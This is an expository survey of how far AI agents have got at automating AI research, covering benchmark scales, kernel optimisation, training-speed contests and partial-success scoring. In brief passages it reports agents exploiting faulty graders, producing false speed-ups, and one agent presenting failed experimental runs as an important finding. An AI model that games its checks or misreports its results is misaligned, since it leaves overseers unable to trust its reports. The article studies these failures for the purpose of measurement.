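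Some useful claims survive. An agent that has matched an expert's result has matched it on every scale, so the date when it did so doesn't depend on the scale. Forecasters can also prefer the scale on which past trends were straight lines, without believing that it measures capability itself. And a sudden acceleration is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. If the pace of progress abruptly doubles when the running time is 50 seconds, it doubles whether measured in seconds, halvings or speed, because changes on the three scales are proportional over a very short stretch. A sharp bend in a trend therefore means that something changed, though Lewis replies that it may have been the test. METR's time horizons and the Epoch index both bend upward in 2024, at about the point when newer, harder tasks were taking over from older ones in each.

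### Working time and money as units

Defenders of measurement reply that some units do have a fixed size, such as an hour of expert labour, which employers already pay by. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the time a human expert would need the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figures literally. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A main author of METR's time-horizon research warns that people often mistake the figure for how long an AI can work alone (METR, 2026).

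Lewis objects that hours of task length are a strange measure of ability. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. If each minute counted equally, that one release would have added more capability than all the AI research before it, which hardly anyone believes. Measured in doublings, the increase sounds far more reasonable: getting from one minute to 293 took more than eight doublings, and Opus 4.6 added about 1.3. Lewis suggests an explanation from the study of human test-taking. The time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so equal gains in ability multiply the length of the tasks within reach. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On jobs taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had recruited for comparison. *How to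 game the METR plot* also suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy.

The reply is much stronger when it concerns time saved in real work. To know whether AI will speed up AI development, we need to know how much labour it replaces there, and hours or dollars measure that directly. Lewis grants that money is probably the least bad measure available. OpenAI has started to publish such figures. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour and tracks where researchers spend their time.

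However, the length of task an agent can complete on a benchmark is a poor guide to the length it can complete at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the lengths of tasks that agents complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times those from OpenAI and 41 times those from Google. Task length at work is still a usable scale, but benchmark scores don't measure it, and only the companies can supply the data that do.

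### A list of the work

Someone who accepts Lewis's objection still has to decide what to track, and Epoch AI's inventory of AI research tasks is one proposal. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The first task listed for the job closest to AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI company does. To avoid this vagueness, Epoch AI split a task in two wherever AI might automate the parts at very different times. The list is most detailed for work that needs research taste, because people disagree most about that.

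Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, with lookups or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does all of it with little or no human involvement |

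Such a list would show which parts of the job a benchmark covers and reveal differences that an average hides. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. It also reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model for its users. That pattern also fits poorly with the argument from checkable tasks, since code is usually among the easier things to check.

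Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and admits that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off a runaway acceleration. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which would make some tasks unnecessary. For example, agents that share information in other ways may never need to write each other a summary memo.

Lewis's objection applies to the ratings as well. They put the stages in order, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so an average rating would have no fixed meaning. The share of fully automated tasks has a different problem, because it depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI does three tasks out of four, the share is 75%. If the list then splits the remaining task into three, the share falls to 50%, though nothing in the company has changed. Weighting each task by the hours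 people used to spend on it would fix this, but would again require records from the companies.

### Indicators from inside the companies

The participants in CSET's workshop came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included both Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D. Toner and colleagues list the indicators the group proposed instead, and mark those that seemed easy to collect and those that seemed especially valuable.

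| Indicator | Easy to collect now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to do messy tasks | | Yes |
| Learning new facts and skills on the job | | Yes |
| Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments | Yes | |
| Benchmarks for ideas and for research strategy | | |
| Size and difficulty of the work that companies hand to AI | | Yes |
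| Gap between a company's internal models and its released ones | Yes | |
| Measured pace of improvement in training methods | Yes | Yes |
| Impressions of researchers at AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Spending, hiring and changes in the tasks that people do | | |

Most AI R&D tasks with automatic scoring belong in the fourth row, which the workshop marked as easy but not as especially valuable. Toner and colleagues arrange the benchmarks as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. AI development cannot become fully automatic until AI reaches the top, but data about the upper rungs may arrive only shortly before that happens. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb each rung. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, though Epoch AI has since used its InnovationEval to test agents on finding new methods.

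One concrete in-company indicator is how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. If that amount falls faster than before, the research behind it is probably going faster too. Another is the share of spending that goes to computing power rather than salaries, since a company that raises it presumably expects machines to do more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes tracking this share, along with how researchers divide their time.

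Outsiders have little access to this information. Companies choose what to publish and may prefer figures that attract investors. Even an invited evaluator faces limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

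Toner and colleagues think that better data might still leave the dispute unsettled, because each side can fit the same results to its own view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer, and predicted a quick jump once somebody fixed it. Similarly, one side sees a growing share of automated tasks as the start of a feedback loop, while the other sees it as rapid progress towards a limit.

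### Where the three readings part

The disagreement becomes easier to test when it is divided into narrower questions.

- **What is missing from a partial result?** If an agent has done the first 60% of a task and the rest is more of the same, the next model will probably finish it. If the missing part is the one that needs judgement, the score could stay where it is for a long time.
- **Can agents find new methods, or do they mostly refine known ones?** The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. Kapoor's position predicts that agents will keep improving at tuning while open-ended research lags well behind.
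- **Does a higher score mean better work?** A grader that lets an agent try thousands of variants also gives it thousands of chances to find a fault in the grader.
- **Is progress speeding up, and in what unit?** People who treat partial success as a warning rely on trends over several years. Those trends join old tests to new ones, and Lewis doubts that the joins are sound.
- **How much faster does the whole process go when AI speeds up parts of it?** Scarce computing power or a few stubborn tasks could hold the total down, as Amdahl's law implies. They could also give way one after another as better models arrive.

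## How far agents have got at speeding up neural network code

Agents do best at making neural network code run faster, and on some of these tasks they now beat code that experts wrote. A computer can compare the new code's output with the old and time both, often within seconds. Sceptics think this kind of fast, easy grading explains most of the agents' success.

### Why kernels are slow

A GPU pairs thousands of arithmetic units with a large memory, and reading that memory is often the slow part. NVIDIA's H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes in that time. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a kernel has to do about 300 operations for each byte it reads. A kernel that adds two arrays of 16-bit numbers does one operation for every six bytes it moves, so the arithmetic units sit idle almost all the time, and faster arithmetic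 would not speed it up.

Fusing operations reduces this traffic. Suppose a network multiplies an array by a number, adds another number, and sets every negative result to zero. With a separate kernel for each step, the GPU reads and writes the whole array three times. A single fused kernel reads it once, does all three steps and writes it once, which takes about a third of the time. Fusion also reduces the number of kernel launches. Each launch takes a few microseconds, which hardly matters for a big operation but can be longer than the computation itself when a language model is generating one word at a time.

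Matrix multiplication needs a different remedy, called tiling. Each number in the result combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other. For two $n \times n$ matrices, a naive kernel fetches $2n^3$ numbers from memory, because it reads the same rows and columns over and over. A tiled kernel copies blocks of $t \times t$ numbers into a small, fast memory on the chip and uses each number $t$ times before discarding it, so it fetches only

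$$\frac{2n^3}{t}$$

With $t = 128$, the traffic falls by a factor of 128.

Programmers can also store numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts memory traffic by half or three quarters, and recent GPUs do low-precision arithmetic faster too. But lower precision increases rounding error, which can make the output wrong.

Even a well-tiled kernel wastes time if the arithmetic units have to wait for each new block. The best kernels load the next block while they multiply the current one, which requires coordinating several parts of the chip at once. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the best kernels still take expert teams months for each new generation of GPU.

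### How an agent searches for a faster kernel

Most kernel-writing systems automate the same cycle of changing, checking and timing code that an agent follows on an Infrathon task. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code, works this way. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a very large version they built at Amazon, in which every agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5.

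The system starts each problem with a definition of the operation in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, but no fast kernel to copy. An archive holds every correct kernel found so far, with its timings and the earlier kernel it came from. One agent, the controller, reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on or calls for a new design, and writes one direction to try. Another agent, the child, edits the code, compiles it and runs it on a GPU. If the output matches the reference, the new kernel joins the archive and the controller chooses again. Several children work on each problem at once.

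A kernel has to handle inputs of various sizes, so the system scores it by its average speed-up over them. For $n$ input sizes, with $t_b$ the baseline's time and $t_k$ the kernel's, the score is

$$R = \left(\prod_{w=1}^{n} \frac{t_b(w)}{t_k(w)}\right)^{1/n}$$

This is a geometric mean, so one very large speedup does less to offset many poor results than it would in an ordinary average. A kernel that is twice as fast on one size and eight times as fast on another scores 4, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

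A better kernel design is often slow in its first version, so a search that always branches from the fastest kernel can miss it. On one problem, a layer of a language model that uses 4-bit numbers, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline speed when the controller told a child to rewrite the attention step for the newest hardware. The rewrite ran at only 1.52 times the baseline. The next child found that the rewritten kernel was running out of the chip's fastest storage and raised its speed to 7.10 times the baseline. A third moved the new attention step into the fastest kernel at that point, which raised that kernel's speed from 12.93 to 13.97. The search eventually reached 27.36, and 93% of the kernels it tried for this problem descended from the slow one. On 75 of 235 problems, the final kernel had at least one ancestor that ran at less than 90% of the best speed so far when the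 search built on it.

Sometimes a correct kernel was slower than an incorrect one. In another problem, the leading kernel used 16-bit arithmetic and passed the official tests at 5.73 times the baseline speed, but its rounding errors were too large on some input sizes that only the team's extra tests covered. Fixing this reduced the speed to 4.17 times the baseline. The search continued from the corrected version and reached 15.20 times.

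Much of the system's strength comes from the number of attempts it can measure. Qu and colleagues compared their controller with a fixed formula for choosing parents, giving each 24 hours. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the number of attempts was equal, it was ahead on only 15 problems. They ran each method once, on an early version of the system, so the result is tentative. A later discovery supports the same conclusion. Agents were holding GPUs while compiling code, which left the GPUs only about 13% busy. An update that mainly fixed this raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold on the same hardware.

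Databricks, a data and AI company, ran into the same limit with its own system, Proteus. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin report that drafts took few resources and were easy to produce in parallel, but progress depended on how fast they could check them. They focused much of their early design work on the checker because agents kept producing false speed-ups.

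These results fit the argument that agents succeed where a computer can grade the work, but random changes would not have got far. In the Amazon run, 98.4% of the kernels the agents tested were correct, and the first 2% of them delivered 81% of the total improvement. The model evidently contained a lot of information about fast kernels before the search began, and the many later attempts mostly refined earlier ones.

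### From KernelBench to the limits of the hardware

KernelBench set the starting point in February 2025. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues gave language models operations written in PyTorch and asked for faster kernels. Their measure, $\text{fast}_p$, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{number of tasks that are correct and have a speed-up above } p}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

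$\text{fast}_0$ is the share of kernels that are correct, $\text{fast}_1$ is the share that are correct and faster than the baseline, and $\text{fast}_2$ is the share that are correct and more than twice as fast. In the first evaluation, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

Agents that could test and revise their work did much better. On an H100, PyTorch's *KernelAgent* beat torch.compile, the library's automatic optimiser, on 65 of the 100 single-operation tasks. Its average speed-up of 1.56 was smaller than the multiples from Amazon, but simple operations leave little to gain. *SOLAR* (2026), a method for estimating the fastest time the hardware allows, puts the average room for improvement over ordinary PyTorch code at 4.3-fold for KernelBench's single operations and 54.6-fold for its larger pieces of models. A threefold speed-up would therefore be near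 the limit for the first group but far from it for the second.

NVIDIA therefore built the hardware limit into the score of its own benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026). SOL stands for "speed of light", NVIDIA's name for that limit. The 235 problems come from 124 real models, and NVIDIA times the kernels on its B200 GPU. If $t_b$ is the baseline's time, $t_k$ the kernel's and $t_{\text{sol}}$ the limit, the score is

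$$S = \frac{t_b - t_{\text{sol}}}{(t_k - t_{\text{sol}}) + (t_b - t_{\text{sol}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that takes 40 scores 80/(20 + 80), or 0.8.

For each of the 235 problems, the Amazon system produced a kernel that NVIDIA's site marked correct. On the 209 problems that its team entered on public leaderboards, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline. On November 11, 2026, it led all three leaderboards, though other teams had briefly overtaken it that month. The team reached 4.04 and 3.62 times the baseline speed on the two general leaderboards, where a perfect kernel would reach about 10 times, and 9.19 times on the leaderboard for low-precision arithmetic, where a perfect kernel would reach about 38 times. Measured in doublings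 of speed, the agents got somewhat more than halfway from the baseline to the limit.

These figures compare agents with other agents, not with people, because AI agents also wrote NVIDIA's baselines. Those agents had to use PyTorch and standard Python packages. The Amazon agents could write in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's lower-level language, and did so for 214 of the 235 problems. Some of the 4.40-fold gain therefore comes from having better tools.

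More than a thousand agents worked at once. People approved repairs to the system, decided which kernels to submit, and moved agents towards problems where the team was close to first place. They also added design suggestions to the prompts for some runs, but they did not choose the parents or directions for individual kernels.

Two of the 209 public kernels were slower than the baseline, one of them only slightly, at 0.96 times its speed. On that problem, a team of agents in *KernelArc* (2026) scored 0.546 after a single agent had stalled at 0.441. Other groups have also attempted the full set. Qu and colleagues list a joint effort by NVIDIA and the coding company Cursor, which used 27 B200 GPUs, and an entry from Recursive, the company behind *First steps toward automated AI research* (June 2026). Recursive's system applied findings from one problem to others, and both people and AI reviewers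 checked its results.

### Against kernels that people wrote

FlashAttention, a family of attention kernels that experts rewrite for each generation of GPU, is a harder comparison. Each rewrite has reportedly been 1.5 to 2 times faster than the last. Oliaro and colleagues first built an autonomous agent with a profiler, documentation and a store of past lessons. It ran on H200 GPUs, with Claude Opus 4.8 active for about 62 hours at a cost of $660, but its code stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3.

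They then gave a general coding agent a simple test program and had a person ask it short questions when it got stuck or said it had reached a limit. For example, the person asked whether FlashAttention was faster in the computation itself or only in total time. In the same week, on the same machine and the same 26 test configurations, this agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. Longer campaigns reached 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and, on the newer Blackwell GPUs, 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

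Across those campaigns, people sent the agent 162 messages, typically a sentence or two long and none containing code, while the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. Oliaro and colleagues found that every large gain followed a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or challenged a supposed limit. The two agents also differed in how their software organised the work, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. If they explain most of it, the agent had enough technical skill to beat the experts but needed a person's questions to use that skill well.

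Other evidence on steering is mixed. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, entered a kernel contest with both fully autonomous and human-assisted agents, and its autonomous entry won one category, ahead of the team's own human-assisted entry. In another team's report on a kernel contest, agents did better on every kernel with expert directions than when working alone. At Amazon, forcing agents to consult reference material produced no measurable gain. Steering probably helps most when an agent is no longer looking in the right place, which general advice at the start cannot fix.

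Agents can also beat experts by solving a narrower problem. Software that serves language models normally uses general kernels, because requests vary in size. Li and colleagues had Proteus write separate kernels for the sizes that one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, uses. On B200s these were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best kernels in vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The agents' advantage here is mainly their lower cost, since engineers could write such kernels too, but few companies would pay them to do so for every model and input size.

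### Larger pieces of software

A faster kernel substantially speeds up a program only if the program spends much of its time in that kernel, a limit known as Amdahl's law. One such program is the system in AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel*. An agent converted one attention kernel from PyTorch to a faster language and tuned it, and the complete system then handled 2.10 times as much work on AMD's MI355 GPUs.

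Fourteen of Infrathon's 25 tasks concern larger components or whole workflows. Hu and colleagues ran six models on all 25 tasks, without steering the agents during a run. The runs used H100s and took more than 10,000 GPU-hours in total. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on six.

The clearest comparison with human researchers comes from a task on reducing memory use. A model that generates video stores intermediate results for the frames it has already made, which take up a lot of memory. A published method by human researchers compresses these results 6.82-fold on average. In 24 hours, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that compresses them 19.86-fold and gives better picture quality, which Hu and colleagues confirmed on 200 samples from each of two datasets. The human method rounds each stored value separately, whereas Claude's program first looks for patterns across the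 values and then gives the most common values the shortest codes, as many file-compression programs do.

How agents should spend their time depends on the size of the code they are optimizing. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs that were each a quarter as long. The best of the short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on single operations, but only 77.3% on whole systems. The comparison covers just two models and six tasks, but it makes sense that an agent needs longer to understand a large system than to try another version of a kernel. The best score also rose during the second half of 135 of the 150 main runs, although the typical gain was only about 3%.

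*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 32 complete programs, mostly scientific software that runs on ordinary processors. Each agent had eight hours per program and no known solution to aim for. The agents' results were correct in 472 of 512 cases. The two best agents, both running Claude models, at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs, while the other fourteen did so for 8 to 17.

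One reason is that changes to a large program affect one another. In a quantum-computing simulation, one edit made the program 1.01 times as fast on its own and 6.4 times as fast once another edit was in place. An agent that tests one change at a time would discard that edit. Trial and error, which works well on kernels, is therefore weaker on larger programs, where the agent has to understand why two changes work better together.

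### Anthropic's two speed-up tests

Anthropic tests successive Claude models on speeding up a kernel and a training script, and equates certain speed-ups with hours of expert work. For the kernel, a 4-fold speed-up corresponds to one hour, 200-fold to eight hours and 300-fold to 40 hours. For the training script, the only threshold is 4-fold, which corresponds to four to eight hours.

Anthropic found in June 2026 that earlier training results had depended on which processor each test happened to run on. It repeated the test on one fixed configuration, with about 30 attempts per model, and averaged the results. The kernel figures, by contrast, are each model's best result.

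| Model | Kernel task | Training task, repeated in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | 3.34× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 30.75× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 35.52× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | 69.61× |

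The training result rose almost 18-fold in a little over a year. The oldest model in the table did roughly what an expert does in half a day to a day, and every model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 has done more. On the kernel task, the last three models tested beat the mark for a full working week of human effort. Anthropic set no higher marks, so the tests provide little more information about how the newest models compare with people.

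Returns diminish quickly on the kernel task. An expert's first eight hours produce a 200-fold speed-up, but the next 32 add only another factor of 1.5. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from fixing a slow first kernel. Mythos 5's 431-fold speed-up is about 1.4 times the expert's 40-hour mark, a real lead but a much smaller one than it appears from the raw number.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reached 427 on the kernel task with an experimental set of tools, against 190 with the standard set. That difference is almost as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 with the standard tools, so a gain from one model to another may partly reflect how well the tools suit each model.

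Persistence also affects the scores. Opus 4.8 did worse on training than Opus 4.7, though their best attempts were close. Its records show that it usually made one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Hu and colleagues saw the same habit in other companies' models. In three runs, an agent announced that it had finished, then raised its score by 7% to 25% after the automatic prompt to continue. Some partial results on these tasks therefore occurred because the agent stopped early, not because it had run out of ideas.

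### Contests in training speed

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. People cut the record from about 45 minutes in 2024 to about three in early 2025, and shared their code. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues turned these improvements into a 19-task test for agents. In each task, agents received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next speed-up. They struggled even with detailed hints, so at that time they were well behind the people who had found the improvements. In a newer test, NanoGPT Bench (2026), agents also have to speed up training, but they don't have to reproduce a known improvement.

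*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extends the testing from speed to nine separate goals, such as using less training data, less memory or a smaller model. Agents start with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and can change almost anything in it, as long as the trained model still predicts text well enough and stays within limits on other resources. Each trial trains a model for up to ten minutes on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. An agent gets 100 trials per goal, or at most about 17 hours of training, and no person takes part after the search begins.

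Chen and colleagues also ran an automatic tuner that could adjust the program's settings but not rewrite its code. The table shows the best results that any of six agent systems achieved with Claude Opus 5.

| Goal | Starting program | Automatic tuner | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the required quality (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Training text used (millions of tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
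| Model size (millions of parameters) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
| Time to answer a long prompt (milliseconds) | 642 | 295 | 29 |

The tuner saved 90 seconds of training time, and the best agent system saved 390. Most of the agents' gain in training time therefore came from changes that tuning alone could not make. How the agents organised their work mattered less than one might expect. A simple system that tried one change at a time and kept whatever helped came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems with more elaborate teams and search methods.

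The results include no human score for comparison, and they may make the agents look better than they are. The required quality is slightly lower than that of the starting program, which makes improvements easier. Each row may also come from a different program, so no single model may achieve all the improvements. The 118-fold cut in memory was possible mostly because nobody had tried to save memory in the original program.

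Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the discoveries could help build a better model. They gave the discoveries to a new search that aimed for model quality and could combine or alter them, then trained the resulting model for an hour. It needed about 2% fewer bits to encode each byte of unseen text than a model of about the same size from the original program. It also had a lower training loss after the same amount of computation. The discoveries therefore still helped in a training run six times as long as the ones that produced them, though this run was still tiny by the standards of AI companies.

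## What finishing part of a task shows

On a speed test, a partial improvement is useful on its own. A training script that runs twice as fast saves money even if an expert could have made it run four times as fast. Partial progress on other AI R&D work is less clearly useful. A replication that produces the wrong numbers may be worth little more than no replication, and an agent that has done "half" of a replication may leave a person with a little work or nearly all of it.

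### Four ways to score 50%

Suppose a task takes an expert 40 hours, and checking someone else's attempt takes 4 hours. An agent that averages 50% could leave the expert with anywhere from 8 hours of work to more than the original 40.

| What lies behind the 50% | What a person still has to do | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half the runs succeed completely | Check runs until one passes, two on average | 8 |
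| Every run gets halfway | Check the work and do the other half | 24 |
| Every run completes the easier half of a checklist | Check the work and do the harder half | 36 |
| Every run makes early gains but misses the decisive idea | Check the work, find the idea, perhaps start again | Up to 44 |

The checklist figure is based on the assumption that the easier items would have taken the expert only a fifth of the time. The 44-hour figure is for the worst case, in which the missing idea makes the agent's early work useless.

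If half the runs succeed completely, a company can pay for more runs until one works, and people only have to check the results. If every run stops at the same place, extra runs don't help. The agent then saves some labour, but a person stays involved in every task until a better model arrives. How long that takes depends on what the agent still can't do.

Real scores contain both complete successes and half-finished work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave each agent a base model with no post-training, a target test, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent could search the web but got no starter code or data. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between the base models' score and that of the makers' own post-trained versions. GPT-5.3 Codex also closed 53% of the gap on function calling, where a model turns a request into a correctly formatted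 command for other software. However, the standard deviation across runs was 3 points for mathematics and 38 for function calling.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max's scores varied even more on function calling, with a mean of 30.8% and a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Three runs scoring 1.5%, 1.5% and 89.4% would give those figures, and the base models score 1.5% with no training. A developer who wanted a function-calling model could therefore run this agent a few times and keep the best result, which would score far above the average.

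### When more attempts help

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds on 10% of runs, ten independent runs have a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of including at least one success, and 22 runs have a 90% chance. An agent that nearly always fails could therefore still complete most tasks, if somebody can identify the successful runs.

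Finding it takes time. Let $v$ be the hours needed to check one run and $h$ the hours needed to do the task by hand. A person who checks runs until one passes will check $1/p$ of them on average, so the agent saves human time only if

$$\frac{v}{p} < h, \quad \text{or} \quad v < p\,h$$

If an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, using it saves time on average only if checking each attempt takes less than a tenth as long as doing the task by hand. The break-even point is the same if the user gives up after ten failures and does the task by hand.

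Kernels pass this test easily because a computer can check one in seconds, but paper replication does not. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, and the people they hired to replicate papers worked on them for about 48 hours. An agent that succeeded a tenth of the time would save those people time only if each check took less than about five hours. The researchers instead built an automatic judge, which costs about $66 per attempt, compared with about $400 for a 12-hour run by OpenAI's o1 model. But the judge relies on a checklist that took weeks to write, and nobody can write one like it for a new experiment because the right result isn't known yet.

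Mistakes in checking also matter more when success is rare. Suppose a checker accepts every good run and 10% of the bad ones. If 10 runs in 100 are good, it accepts those 10 and 9 bad ones, so almost half of the runs it accepts are bad. If 50 are good, it accepts those 50 and 5 bad ones, so only about 9% are bad.

Finally, attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. On MLE-bench, eight attempts won far fewer medals than eight independent attempts would have. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *PAPERBENCHX*, which extended paper replication to 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Ten models each tried every paper once, and 80 of the 930 attempts fully succeeded. If each model had been equally likely to succeed on any paper, at least one of the ten would have succeeded on about 55 papers. In fact, the successes covered only 22 papers, and every model failed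 on the other 71. Repeated runs of a single agent would probably have covered even fewer, because switching models ought to help more than rerunning the same one.

### The easy items on a checklist

PaperBench gives credit both for code that looks right and for results that match the original paper. When it came out in April 2025, the best agent in the main comparison, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. When the agent was changed so that it could not stop early and had new instructions to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

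That version of o1 scored 43.4% when the judge graded only the code, without running it. Much of its credit on the full test must therefore have come from code that looked right but didn't reproduce the paper's results. The scripts agents submitted to rerun the experiments ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although they were allowed 12 hours.

A score of 21% is more than a fifth of the way to a human expert, because the experts also fell well short of 100%. Eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempted a few of the papers. On three of them, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. Even the original researchers' code would probably not get full marks, since it is often incomplete or has bugs.

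The checklists in *PAPERBENCHX* separate the stages of the work more clearly. An agent has to build a scientific model, run it in the software that specialists use, and confirm that the results support the paper's claim. Wu and colleagues then rerun everything from scratch and grade only the output of that rerun. They count a score above 90% as full reproduction. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. It scored 73% on building models, 69% on running them and 53% on validating the results.

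When GPT-6 Astra tried to reproduce a paper about a component that couples light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validation. Simulation software can produce plausible numbers even when the agent has simulated the wrong device, so an agent can complete every step without reproducing any of the paper's results. A person who takes over then has to find which earlier choice was wrong, and may have to check all of them.

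Partial success helped predict full success, but most attempts that did well on the partial measures still failed. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running the model, 53 (17%) reached full reproduction, compared with 27 of the other 626 (4%). The papers were in natural science and robotics, so these percentages may not apply to machine learning, where agents are more familiar with the software.

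The average score on PostTrainBench also doesn't show the large difference between the easy and hard parts of the task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first evaluation, raised the average across its seven tests from 7.5% for the untrained base models to 23.2%. The makers' own versions of the models score 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. But the base models reach 18.1% without training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, largely because they then answer in the right format. Measured from 18.1%, the agent closed only 15% of the gap.

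Nearly all of the agent's lead over the prompted models came from function calling, where it scored 75.9% and they scored 1.7%. On the other six tests, ten hours of training by the agent did about as well as putting a few examples in the prompt. Training was slightly ahead on science questions and creative writing and behind on the other four.

### A score of 65% with nothing finished

The Epoch Automation Reports, published in October 2026, tested agents on work done at Epoch, a research institute, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had one attempt per task, with no help and about as much context as a new employee would get.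 Most of this is work about AI rather than work on building it, but both involve planning experiments and interpreting results.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the rubric points on average, but completed none of the tasks to a usable standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They warn that earning 65% of the points need not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have earned those points on the easier items.

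Some results contained little that a person could have kept, as one failure illustrates. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Most of the experiment had worked, and a rubric can give points for that, but the conclusion was wrong and the experiment needed rerunning. Someone who read only the write-up might not have noticed the error.

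The count of zero slightly understates what the models can do, because Hong and colleagues had removed a task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents master them will always make agents appear to finish nothing. The institute's history is therefore more informative than the zero. When the researcher Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed all of the tasks.

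### When the decisive step is missing

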